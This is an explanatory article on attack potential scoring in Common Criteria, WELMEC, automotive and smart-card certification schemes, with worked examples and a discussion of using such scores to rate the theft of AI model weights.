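# Attack potential scoring in Common Criteria and automotive security standards, and its use for rating the theft of AI model weights

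## What attack potential scoring is and why weight-theft ratings might need it

Attack potential scoring is a way to rate the effort needed to attack a product or system. An assessor picks one attack, gives it points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and adds up the points. Laboratories that certify the security of IT products use the method, and the car industry and weights and measures authorities have adapted it.

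*Software Examination by Means of Risk Assessment* (2026) scores an attack in which the user of a measuring instrument guesses its four-digit administrator password. The guide is for makers and examiners of instruments such as taximeters and electricity meters, and comes from WELMEC, the body through which the measurement authorities of EU and EFTA countries cooperate. Each try takes at most 10 seconds, so trying all 10,000 codes takes at most 100,000 seconds, or about 1.15 days. An attack that takes more than a day but less than a week earns 1 point for time. The other factors earn 0 because anyone who can operate a PC can type in codes, and the user already has the instrument and needs no inside information or special tools. The attack therefore scores 1 in total, while attacks at the hard end of the same scale score 25 or more.

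### Where the method comes from

WELMEC took its points from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation method of Common Criteria. Common Criteria (formally ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. A sponsor, often the product's developer, requests an evaluation. An independent evaluator examines the product and looks for ways to break it, and an evaluation authority reviews that work and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a companion report to the current edition, names two arrangements for mutual recognition between countries, so a laboratory's verdict has to mean the same thing in each participating country.

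ISO/IEC 18045 defines the minimum work an evaluator must do, and one of its annexes explains how to score attacks. The same text is available for free as the Common Criteria evaluation methodology.

The relevant standard for cars is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), which covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles from first concept to decommissioning. Engineers who follow it label each attack by how feasible it is, and *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists the points of ISO/IEC 18045 among the permitted ways to assign the label. The label runs in the opposite direction from the points, so an attack that takes little effort has *high* feasibility and one that takes very great effort has *very low* feasibility.

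### The five factors

*Elapsed time* is the total time it takes to notice that a weakness might exist, work out how to use it, and carry out the attack. *Expertise* is general skill that carries over from one product to another. WELMEC counts anyone who can browse websites as a layman, and anyone who can write, build and use software for a specific task as an expert.

*Knowledge of the target* is information about the specific product, and it earns more points the more closely guarded it is. A manual that ships only with the instrument counts as restricted, while a password set by a verification officer counts as critical. *Window of opportunity* covers how long the attacker needs access to the product, how likely somebody is to notice, and, where attacks destroy hardware, how many units they need. *Equipment* ranges from free downloads, through tools the attacker can easily buy or write,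 to tools that must be specially built.

The factors can substitute for one another. An expert may save months of work, and a freely distributed attack tool may remove the need for an expert. Where such a substitution is possible, Common Criteria has the assessor score the combination with the lower total. An attack gets no total in one case, when the window of opportunity is too short for it to work. This happens, for example, if an attack on a secret key takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week.

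Four attacks that WELMEC scored show how the factors combine:

| Attack on a measuring instrument | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a four-digit administrator password | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forge a measurement protected by a checksum with a secret starting value | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Work out that secret starting value from captured data | 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
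| Break the encryption on settings sent between components | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 24 |

### Paths, bands and resistance

The product or system under assessment is the *target of evaluation*. An *attack path* is the specific sequence of steps that the assessor scores, and a target normally has several. For example, one of the two checksum attacks in the table recovers the secret starting value. It scores 18 points because it requires searching about 4.3 billion possibilities with a purpose-written program and several thousand captured datasets. Forging a measurement doesn't require that value, because a mathematical property of the checksum lets a competent user combine genuine datasets into a new one that passes the check. That path scores 6 points. Although 18 is a fair score for the first path, it would be very misleading as a rating of how safe the measurements are.

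A *band* is a range of totals that share one label. In Common Criteria, totals from 14 to 19 are "moderate" and totals from 20 to 24 are "high". The *resistance level* is the strongest class of attacker that the assessor judges the target can withstand, and it depends on which attacks succeed. If an evaluator breaks a product with a 21-point attack, the attack is in the "high" band, but the product's resistance is only "moderate", one band lower. A successful attack in a lower band would reduce the resistance level further.

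WELMEC's rule for combining time scores can underrate attacks that have several long steps. Suppose a taxi driver inflates fares by reaching the cable that carries pulses from the wheel to the taximeter, then pushing in a needle to feed in extra pulses. Both steps are necessary, so WELMEC tells assessors to keep the higher of the two time scores, because it considers the time scale logarithmic. But above one month the scale is close to linear, with 7 points for up to two months, 10 for up to three and 13 for up to four. Two consecutive steps of just under two months each take almost four months in total and should score 13, but the rule gives 7. The difference matters little for a taximeter, but in an attack that takes a well-funded team many months, six points can move the total by a whole band.

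### Effort, probability and harm

The total measures the effort an attack requires, not the probability that anyone will attempt it or the damage that would follow. ISO/SAE separately defines attack feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack path and impact as the estimated size of the damage or physical harm. Risk combines the two.

WELMEC then converts effort into a probability score from 5 (very likely) to 1 (very unlikely) and multiplies it by the impact. The password guess, with its total of 1, gets a 5. If a successful guess affects a large number of measurements, the impact is 1 and the risk is 5, which is acceptable only in the lowest of six risk classes. If the attacker has to repeat the work by hand for every measurement, guessing the password still takes 1.15 days, but the impact is one third and the risk rounds to 2, which is acceptable in the four lowest classes.

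Converting effort to probability assumes that easy attacks happen and hard ones mostly don't. This assumption can fail because of attackers' motives. Nobody may care to attack a weak product, and a rich, patient adversary may accept enormous effort for a valuable prize. Common Criteria treats the probability of an attack as difficult to derive from the attacker's motivation, except when that motivation is extremely low or high.

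WELMEC lets assessors count motive, which can easily blur the distinction between an attacker's motive and the difficulty of the attack. The assessor gives up to 3 points each for how little the attacker would gain, how few people would fall under suspicion, and how severe the punishment would be. The sum then becomes the minimum for both the expertise score and the equipment score. With a sum of 6, the password attack goes from 1 point to 13, though typing in the codes is no harder. Readers who see the 13 need to know that it already includes motive.

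### Model weights and the people who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and that encode what it can do. One set of files holds the result of all the data, computing power and research used in training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND estimated that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief with the weights needs only hardware to run them on and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to infer from them. The developer can't monitor or restrict what the stolen copy does. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time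 had leaked irreversibly.

Developers want to know which attackers could steal a model's weights because defences against a lone amateur and defences against an intelligence service differ greatly in cost and inconvenience. Governments also want to know because several developers have published frameworks that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. Outsiders can judge such a promise only if they and the developer both understand how well particular measures protect against particular attackers. RAND makes the same argument and adds that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far outside its company.

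Its answer includes a table that rates 38 ways of getting at the weights from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. The researchers set each rating near the centre of a range of expert opinion. They also published real-world examples and commentary for each type of attack, but a reader still can't tell which judgments led to a given rating. For example, experts might have given a physical attack on a data centre a 2 because the equipment was rare, or because the attacker would need an employee's knowledge of the building. A developer would respond differently to each reason, and a critic would need different evidence to dispute it.

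Assigning points to each of the five factors would make those judgments explicit, but whether this would improve the ratings depends on what counts as an improvement.

### Transparency, reproducibility and accuracy

A rating is *transparent* if a reader can see which judgments produced it. WELMEC's checksum example is transparent enough for a reader to find a discrepancy and question it. According to the written justification, the search for the secret starting value takes "a few hours", which would earn 0 points for time, but the table lists 1. The extra point may cover writing the program or collecting the data, but the justification doesn't make this clear.

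*Reproducibility* means that independent assessors who rate the same attack reach the same result. Careful assessors can publish every step and still disagree. For the four-digit password, WELMEC counted the time needed to try every code. Common Criteria has a similar example, a pass number at an unguarded terminal, but counts the average search time. With 5,026 permitted codes and 60 tries an hour, an attacker succeeds after 2,513 tries on average, or about 42 hours. By that method, guessing the measuring instrument's password takes about 14 hours, which is under a day and earns 0 points.

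In that case the disagreement doesn't matter, since 0 and 1 fall in the same band. But the encryption attack scores 24 points, which gives it a risk score of 2 and bars the design from WELMEC's two strictest classes. One more point for any factor would lower the risk score to 1 and allow the design in those classes.

Assessors can also agree on scores without the public seeing why. Common Criteria treats repeatable and reproducible results as a universal principle, and evaluators must document their estimates and reasons. But they do this in a technical report for the evaluation authority, and outsiders may see only the certificate. The report may contain proprietary details that must be removed before even the sponsor reads it. Finding an attack path also often depends on the evaluator's experience, and for vulnerabilities that an evaluator happens upon during other work, the methodology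 allows an approach that is not reproducible. Two laboratories that would score a path identically may therefore reach different verdicts on a product because only one of them thought of the path.

*Accuracy* is how closely the score matches the effort the attack really takes. A rule that gave every attack 12 points would be perfectly transparent and reproducible, but worthless. Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven", and assessors may need to adjust them for different technologies.

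The direct way to test a rating's accuracy is to carry out the attack and record what it required. Evaluators do this for some attacks and estimate the rest. For weight theft, there is little public record of attacks by well-resourced states, where the stakes are highest. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew about had never become public.

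## The Common Criteria general scoring table

The points that WELMEC and the car industry use come from a table in an annex to ISO/IEC 18045.

### From the 1999 methodology to the current edition

The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999), sponsored by government agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, contains the first version of the Common Criteria scoring table. At the time, evaluators used attack potential to measure how well mechanisms such as passwords withstood guessing and, in another analysis, to look for weaknesses in any non-cryptographic security function. They considered the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, as smart-card laboratories still do.

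ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2008), an earlier edition of ISO/IEC 18045, defined no evaluator actions for some of the most demanding requirements because no generally agreed guidance existed. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) is the free counterpart of the 2022 edition. The corrections in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) generally apply to both.

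The fourth edition, now in force, replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026. Its foreword lists updated terminology, revised evaluator tasks and alignment with the companion criteria, ISO/IEC 15408, which ISO/IEC began to reissue the same month, but it lists no change to the points. Certification schemes switch editions on their own timetables. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, lists the 2022 release and still accepts some applications under the older version 3.1. The points and bands below come from the 2022 release.

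### The points and what they mean

Common Criteria divides elapsed time into ten steps:

| Time needed, up to | 1 day | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

The other four factors have named levels:

| Factor | Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
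| Expertise | Layman | 0 | No particular expertise |
| | Proficient | 3 | Familiar with how this type of product behaves in security matters |
| | Expert | 6 | Knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, the classic attacks, and techniques for devising new ones |
| | Multiple experts | 8 | Distinct steps need experts in different fields |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Available to anyone, for example on the internet |
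| | Restricted | 3 | The developer controls it and shares it under non-disclosure agreements |
| | Sensitive | 7 | Only members of specified teams at the developer have access |
| | Critical | 11 | Only a few individuals have it, on a strict need-to-know basis |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited | 0 | No risk of detection and no difficulty in obtaining samples |
| | Easy | 1 | Less than a day of access and fewer than 10 samples |
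| | Moderate | 4 | Less than a month of access and fewer than 100 samples |
| | Difficult | 10 | At least a month of access or at least 100 samples |
| | None | no total | The attack can't work in the time or with the samples available |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Readily available, such as a debugger or a simple attack script |
| | Specialised | 4 | Obtainable without undue effort, such as power analysis tools, hundreds of linked PCs or an extensive attack program |
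| | Bespoke | 7 | Specially made, subject to controlled distribution, or very expensive |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 | Distinct steps need different types of bespoke equipment |

Assessors estimate time for the defender's worst case. In the pass-number example from the previous section, this is when the user chooses a code of the shortest permitted length.

The level for multiple experts applies only if their fields are strictly different, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Otherwise the assessor scores the highest single level regardless of team size, so ten experts in one field score 6 points and any number of proficient people score 3. The rule for equipment is slightly more generous, because two clearly different sets of specialised test equipment used for distinct steps count as bespoke.

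An attack that needs several kinds of inside knowledge likewise gets only the highest of their scores. The design of an open-source product counts as public, but source code that a developer guards closely may count as sensitive or even critical.

Some attacks score high for time and low for access because they need months of preparation on the attacker's own premises but only a brief visit to the target. The level "none" applies when, for example, an attack takes two weeks at a site where regular patrols would catch the intruder sooner. Assessors can't assume this protection if attackers can reach the target over a network, or if the assessors don't know what its physical surroundings will be.

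The highest possible total is 57, but all totals of 25 or more fall in one band. No single factor scores more than 19 points, so a long attack time alone can't take an attack beyond the Moderate band. For example, an attack scores exactly 25 if it needs an expert (6), sensitive knowledge (7), specialised equipment (4), a month of work (4) and a few weeks of access (4).

### Bands and AVA_VAN levels

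AVA_VAN is the Common Criteria requirement for vulnerability analysis. Each of its five levels sets the strength of attacker that the product must withstand, and the cheapest successful attack determines which levels the product can meet:

| Total of the cheapest successful attack | Band of that attack | Strongest attacker the product withstands | AVA_VAN levels it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None |
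| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High | 1 to 5 |

The one-level gap between an attack's label and the product's resistance, as in the earlier 21-point example, follows from the definitions. An attacker with High attack potential can carry out any attack that scores up to 24 points, so a product resists that attacker only if every successful attack scores at least 25, which is Beyond High. For AVA_VAN.5, ISO/IEC requires resistance to High attackers but accepts weaknesses that only Beyond High attackers could exploit, so a product can be certified even if the evaluator knows of a way to break it.

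The pass-number example in Common Criteria contains a slip of this kind. The attack scores 1, and the example describes the attack potential it requires as below Basic. By the table, an attack that scores 1 is Basic, and the product's resistance is below Basic. The example also describes access to the terminals as easy, a level that would raise the total to 2. Unlimited access, which scores 0, fits better because nobody controls access to these terminals.

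AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 require resistance to the same attacker but differ in how the evaluator searches for weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.2, ISO/IEC prescribes an unstructured analysis, in which the evaluator considers generic weaknesses and known flaws in similar products. At AVA_VAN.3, the search concentrates on areas that looked suspicious during the rest of the evaluation, such as an unnecessarily complex interface. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, the evaluator methodically examines all the design evidence, following a plan made in advance. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the search of public sources must also include conference proceedings and university theses.

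### From candidate attacks to a verdict

The level comes from the security target, the document that states what the product is supposed to protect and against whom. Its author scores the attacks that must not succeed and takes the highest total. If that total is Moderate, the author can claim AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The author may also describe the assumed attackers factor by factor, for example as experts with specialised equipment.

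The evaluator then lists possible attacks on the product in its intended setting and estimates their totals on paper. Attacks plainly within or beyond the attacker's means need no calculation at this stage. The evaluator, acting as an attacker at the claimed level, runs penetration tests where the paper estimate needs confirmation. The evaluator must calculate a total for every attack that proves exploitable, and the product fails if even one of these totals is below the threshold for the claimed level.

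Evaluators don't have to complete every attack, but they must show that an attacker could. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, the evaluator must work out how an attacker would get the rest. The attacker might measure some of the missing bits and find the others by exhaustive search. Sometimes the evaluator can prove that an attack is possible only by carrying it out in full and scoring the resources it took. The evaluator should finish with a step-by-step script that would work on another copy of the product.

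Suppose a sponsor claims AVA_VAN.4 for a document viewer, and the evaluator finds that an attacker can take control of it with a malformed file. An expert (6 points) needs three weeks (4) to find the flaw and build the file. The expert also needs a specification that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement (3), less than a day of access to the product (1) and an extensive attack program (4). The total is 18, which is Moderate. AVA_VAN.4 requires at least 20, so the product fails, though it could still meet AVA_VAN.3.

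Changing one factor by one level may or may not change the band. If the work took two weeks instead of three, the total would fall to 16 and the band would stay the same. If instead the developer had kept the specification within one internal team, it would count as sensitive and earn 7 points. The total would then be 22, in the High band, and the viewer would meet AVA_VAN.4 even though its code, including the flaw, was unchanged. If the specification later became public, the total would fall to 15 and the viewer would no longer meet AVA_VAN.4.

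Scoring attacks one at a time can also overrate a product, because one weakness may make another easier to exploit. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses together may justify a lower rating than any of them would alone, but it leaves the size of the reduction to the evaluator.

### Two adaptations for software

The general table is meant for any technology, so evaluators must decide for themselves what "expert" or "specialised" means for a particular kind of product. In 2015 the European certification authorities recognised two technical domains with their own guidance, both for hardware: smart cards and hardware devices with security boxes.

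Bergé, Furgel and colleagues (2015), in *D33.1 Addendum to CEM*, tried to provide similar guidance for separation kernels, small operating-system cores that keep programs apart on one computer. They wrote it for EURO-MILS, an EU-funded project on secure virtualisation. The addendum redefines the five factors for these kernels, scores identification and exploitation separately, and covers how to combine the scores of partial attacks. It also defines some of the evaluator tasks that the general methodology leaves undefined.

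The addendum's catalogue of attacks may be its most useful part for scoring, because an evaluator can compare a new attack with a scored example instead of relying on the general definitions alone. Each entry describes an attack, its effect and its impact on the product, and ends with example ratings. One entry describes overflowing a memory buffer in the kernel. Another describes using a DMA controller, which can read and write memory without going through the processor, to reach a protected area.

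Bergé and colleagues offered all this as a suggestion. Ten years later, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, still found no commonly recognised source of attack methods for evaluating software. Further adaptations are under way. The Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF, 2026) names an ISO/IEC project on applying attack potential to technology based on deep learning.

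Andrukiewicz and Krawiec run the testing laboratory of Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications (NIT). The laboratory wanted authorisation to evaluate products at the "high" assurance level of the EU's certification scheme. It was testing a software product for which a European standard requires AVA_VAN.5, and it had to prove that its penetration tests were demanding enough.

The product was a module for remote electronic signatures. It checks that a signer has logged in and authorised a particular document, then activates the signing key in a separate cryptographic unit. The laboratory tried to make that unit sign for somebody who had never logged in, by building a program that posed as the service's front end and sent false requests through its message queue. The laboratory also tried to crash the service.

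Andrukiewicz and Krawiec took their points from CSPN, a French certification scheme for software that has only two levels of equipment. The table below shows their scores, then the points for the same levels in the general table, and then the points under a stricter reading of two factors:

| Factor | NIT's level and reason | NIT's points | General table, same levels | General table, stricter reading |
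|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month, to study two types of software and bombard them with malformed input | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts, because the attack required complex software | 8 | 8 | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge | Critical, because the laboratory reviewed the source code | 11 | 11 | 7 (sensitive) |
| Access | Easy, as a user without privileges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised software | 2 | 4 | 4 |
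| Total | | 29 | 31 | 25 |

The stricter reading is at least as defensible. Common Criteria reserves "multiple experts" for strictly different fields, and complex software alone doesn't show that two fields were involved. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec also use the software's complexity to justify the equipment score, so the difficulty of writing it counts twice. Source code that a whole development team can read is sensitive knowledge rather than critical.

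Lowering any one factor by a level changes the band for a total of 25 points, but not for a total of 31, which would still be at least 27. Access could arguably count as unlimited, since the attack needed only an ordinary user's access to the front end. The 25-point total would then drop to 24, which is High, and a product vulnerable to this attack would fail AVA_VAN.5.

Andrukiewicz and Krawiec don't report whether the attack worked. An attack that scores 29 wouldn't change the verdict even if it succeeded, because AVA_VAN.5 only requires resistance to attacks that score below 25. An easier attack might still succeed if this one failed, so the result would say little about the target's security either way. The score is better evidence about the laboratory, which needed to show that it could mount demanding attacks.

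As a check, the laboratory rated the attack with CVSS, a widely used system for scoring software flaws, and found its attack complexity to be "high". Andrukiewicz and Krawiec conclude that their method is correct and verifiable. That conclusion is too strong, because CVSS grades attack complexity only as low or high and so can't distinguish an attack of 29 points from one of 20.

### Whether the points can be added

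The levels of each factor are ordinal, so their definitions rank them but don't fix the distances between them. The table scores critical knowledge 4 points above sensitive knowledge, but the definitions only establish that it is harder to get. Adding the scores treats these distances as real quantities.

This can change whether a product passes. Suppose one attack needs only an expert with bespoke equipment, so it scores 6 + 7 = 13, which is Enhanced-Basic. Another needs only a proficient person with sensitive knowledge and specialised equipment, so it scores 3 + 7 + 4 = 14, which is Moderate. A product vulnerable only to the 14-point attack meets AVA_VAN.3, and one vulnerable to the 13-point attack doesn't. If sensitive knowledge scored 5 points instead of 7, the knowledge levels would still be in the right order, but the second attack would score 12 and rank as the easier of the two. Both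 products would then fail.

Adding the scores also assumes that a step in one factor makes the same difference whatever the levels of the others. Common Criteria acknowledges that the factors are often not independent. For example, people with little expertise can usually make less use of sophisticated equipment. This led to double counting in the NIT scores, where one piece of difficult programming raised the scores for both expertise and equipment.

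The rule that assessors take the lower-scoring combination solves part of the problem, because it weighs expertise against time. Suppose an expert can carry out an attack in one month, which scores 10 points (6 for expertise and 4 for time). If a layman would need two months, the layman's route scores 7 and sets the rating. At three months the two routes tie at 10. At four months the layman's route scores 13, so the expert's 10 points set the rating.

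The rate depends on how the scale converts time into points. Above one month, the scale is close to linear. Below that, going from one week to two adds 1 point and going from two weeks to a month adds 2, so the scale isn't strictly logarithmic, which would require every doubling to add the same number of points. After four months the points rise more slowly and stop at 19, so a year scores the same as a decade.

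In the NIT attack, this exchange rate matters more than any disagreement about a single level. The laboratory had the source code because it was evaluating the product, and the code accounts for 11 of the attack's 31 points. If the same experts could have found the attack without any inside knowledge, it would score 23 on the general table if they took three months and 26 if they took four. The choice between High and Beyond High would then depend on an estimate of how long they would have needed, which they never tested.

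Common Criteria claims only that its approach "should give a better indication" of resistance, and calls the table a guide. The evaluation authority can require different values or another method. None of the five factors covers unlikely chance events, so evaluators may justify a different rating for an attack that relies on one. They may also choose values between the listed ones. For example, an attack that needs twenty samples is just inside the moderate range, so an evaluator may give it 2 or 3 points for access instead of 4. Intermediate values make the jumps between levels smaller, but they give evaluators more scope to reach different ratings.

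None of these caveats explains why the sum should track effort. A committee could justify the sum by scoring attacks of known difficulty and adjusting the points until the totals matched those difficulties. Without this calibration, the sum is a convention that lets evaluators treat similar attacks alike.

The objection applies only when each attack is harder than the other on some factor, as with the expert's bespoke equipment and the proficient person's inside knowledge. If one attack demands at least as much as the other on every factor, any points that preserve the order of the levels will rank the two the same way. In WELMEC's examples, breaking the encryption needs as much time as guessing the four-digit password and more of everything else, so it is the harder attack under any such scale.

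## The smart-card scoring tables

An attack on a chip may take an expert months to develop but take others only minutes to repeat. The general table can't show this difference because it gives one time score for both finding the attack and carrying it out. Chip evaluators therefore score each factor twice, once for *identification* (working out the attack and showing that it works) and once for *exploitation* (repeating it on another chip of the same type). They add all of these scores to get the attack's total.

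Smart-card evaluators kept this distinction when Common Criteria version 3.1 dropped it for products in general. According to *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), an earlier edition of their rules, organisations that rely on certificates need to know both how hard an attack is to develop and how hard it is to repeat, because it may become much easier once someone publishes a script for it.

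The current rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They belong to EUCC, the EU certification scheme that uses Common Criteria. ENISA's web page for the rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, lists version 2 as applicable and dates the final file to 16 December 2025. The points below come from the February 2025 draft of version 2.

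### Finding an attack and repeating it

Suppose an expert needs three weeks to work out an attack on a card. In one case the result is a program that anyone can run in ten minutes. In the other, an expert has to spend another three weeks on every new card. Counting only time and expertise, the two attacks score as follows:

| Effort to repeat the attack | General table | Smart-card identification | Smart-card exploitation | Smart-card total |
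|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, anyone | 4 + 6 = 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 8 |
| Three weeks, an expert | 7 + 6 = 13 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 18 |

The gap between the attacks is 3 points on the general table and 10 on the smart-card table.

ENISA assumes that different people carry out the two phases and that the first attacker gives the second a complete script. For an attack that disturbs a chip at a precise moment, the script includes the timing and location, so the second attacker doesn't have to find them. ENISA calls this the worst case because rival criminals might not share what they know.

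Exploitation normally earns no points if the first attack reveals a master key that every card of the type shares. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) gives two examples of how much this can matter. GlobalPlatform is an industry body for secure chips, and PSA Certified is its scheme for chips in connected devices. In both examples, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power or clock, or fires an electromagnetic pulse, so that the chip skips the signature check on its start-up software. Finding the right settings takes an expert more than a week with specialised equipment, which scores 11 points.

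If disturbing the chip exposes a secret common to all devices, exploitation scores 2 and the total is 13. Exploitation scores 9 and the total rises to 20 if the attacker has to repeat the disturbance on each device. The chips are equally easy to disturb, so the 7-point difference comes entirely from how the manufacturer manages its keys. ENISA's rule would make the difference slightly larger, because the shared-secret attack would score 0 for exploitation and 11 in total.

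The same attack on the same card can also score less a few years later. The time and expertise spent developing a new technique count toward the score only until the certification authorities decide that the technique has matured.

### The current points and bands

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
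| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
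| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not required | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
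| | Critical | 9 | – |

Time scores higher in exploitation than in identification, where a day's work adds 1 point instead of 3. This is probably because an attacker does the identification work once but must repeat exploitation on every card.

Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product. They may use the four-month step only if they can extrapolate from measurements, for example from the part of a key they have already recovered. An attack that takes too long to be useful counts as *not practical*, which puts the product in the highest band for that attack. That limit depends on the card. Extracting a card's individual keys in a week is useless if the issuer cancels them within days of the card being lost, but an attack that takes a year may still be useful if the card holds a key for the whole system.

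The bands differ from those of the general table:

| Strongest attacker the product withstands | General table | Smart cards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

A total means little unless the reader knows which table it came from. If the lowest-scoring successful attack on a product totals 25 points, the product's resistance is High on the general table but Moderate on the smart-card table. AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers with High attack potential, needs at least 31 points on the smart-card table.

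These bands and most of the points are the same as in 2013. The main changes since then concern how evaluators choose a level.

### Samples, tools and design secrets

The smart-card rules replace window of opportunity with the number of samples. An attacker can buy a card and work on it at home for as long as necessary. But the attacker may need many cards, because some attacks work on only a fraction of them, some destroy them, and some combine data from several.

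An attack is rated "not practical" if it uses up too many of the cards in existence. For a production run of n cards, the limit for identification is 2,000 or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower. The limit for exploitation is the lower of 500 and n/(1 + (log n)³). With 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation.

Equipment classes now have price limits, which apply to the purchase price of each tool:

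| Class | Price | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to €10,000 | PC, high-end graphics card, low-end oscilloscope, software for sending malformed input |
| Specialised | €10,000 to €200,000 | High-end laser workstation, micro-probing station, low-end focused ion beam |
| Bespoke | Over €200,000 | High-end focused ion beam, atomic force microscope |

Two assessors can agree more easily on a price than on a phrase such as "without undue effort". ENISA still treats price as a guide and leaves borderline cases to the evaluator, partly because tools get cheaper and easier to find. In 2013, Common Criteria classed every focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and rewiring circuits inside a chip, as bespoke. The equipment score for an attack that needs a low-end one in both phases has since dropped from 11 points to 7.

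ENISA also expects any attack with bespoke equipment to reach at least Moderate, but the points don't guarantee this. If the disturbance that exposed a shared secret had needed bespoke equipment, it would have scored 15, which is below the lowest band. GlobalPlatform also considers such an attack easy enough to fail a chip at its lowest laboratory-tested level.

The 2013 rules graded knowledge of the target by type of document, with design descriptions rated sensitive and source code critical. ENISA now grades it by how well the developer protects the information, and a site audit must confirm this protection for the higher grades. Critical information is available to teams on a strict need-to-know basis. Critical+ covers information that only a few individuals can access, such as chip design databases that are unusable without the developer's own tools and so large that copying them would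 probably attract attention. In the general table, both grades fall under "critical". Evaluators don't count the same information again in exploitation, because the script already contains whatever the second attacker needs.

The expertise levels have also become more specific. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings explained in a manual. An expert can implement a newly published attack, adapt a complex one to a new target, or operate tools that can't be mastered from a manual alone. Laboratories develop their own recipes over many evaluations, so ENISA tells them to rate the attack as if outsiders had to carry it out.

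### Open samples

Evaluators can often work faster with special chips that ordinary buyers can't get. An *open sample* lets them run their own test software without some of the finished product's protections. On a *sample with known secrets*, they know or choose the key or PIN they are trying to extract.

To make a chip reveal a key with flashes of light, the evaluator has to find the right beam width, energy, position and moment, and a finished card may disable itself when it detects an attempt. On an open sample, the evaluator can scan for weak spots without that risk, then return to the real product. An evaluator who already knows the key can check whether a recovered part is correct and estimate how long the rest would take. Some attacks, including those that use machine learning, require a chip with a known key because the attacker must first learn how the chip's signals depend on the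 key.

A real attacker may not have such chips, so an evaluator who uses them makes two calculations. One estimates the attack without them, and the other scores what the evaluator did and adds points for obtaining the samples. The lower total normally counts. Here is an invented example:

| | Without open samples | With open samples |
|---|---|---|
| Identification time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 2 |
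| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Access | More than 100 samples: 3 | Fewer than 10 samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Open samples | Not required: 0 | Sensitive: 5 |
| Exploitation (under a day, proficient, specialised) | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 25 | 24 |

The attack scores 24, so the product withstands Enhanced-Basic attackers. If the developer kept the open samples in-house under the strictest controls, they would count as critical and raise the second total to 28. The attack would then score 25, the lower estimate, and the product would move up to Moderate even though the chip is the same. The points for samples have risen since 2013, when sensitive samples earned 4 and critical ones 6.

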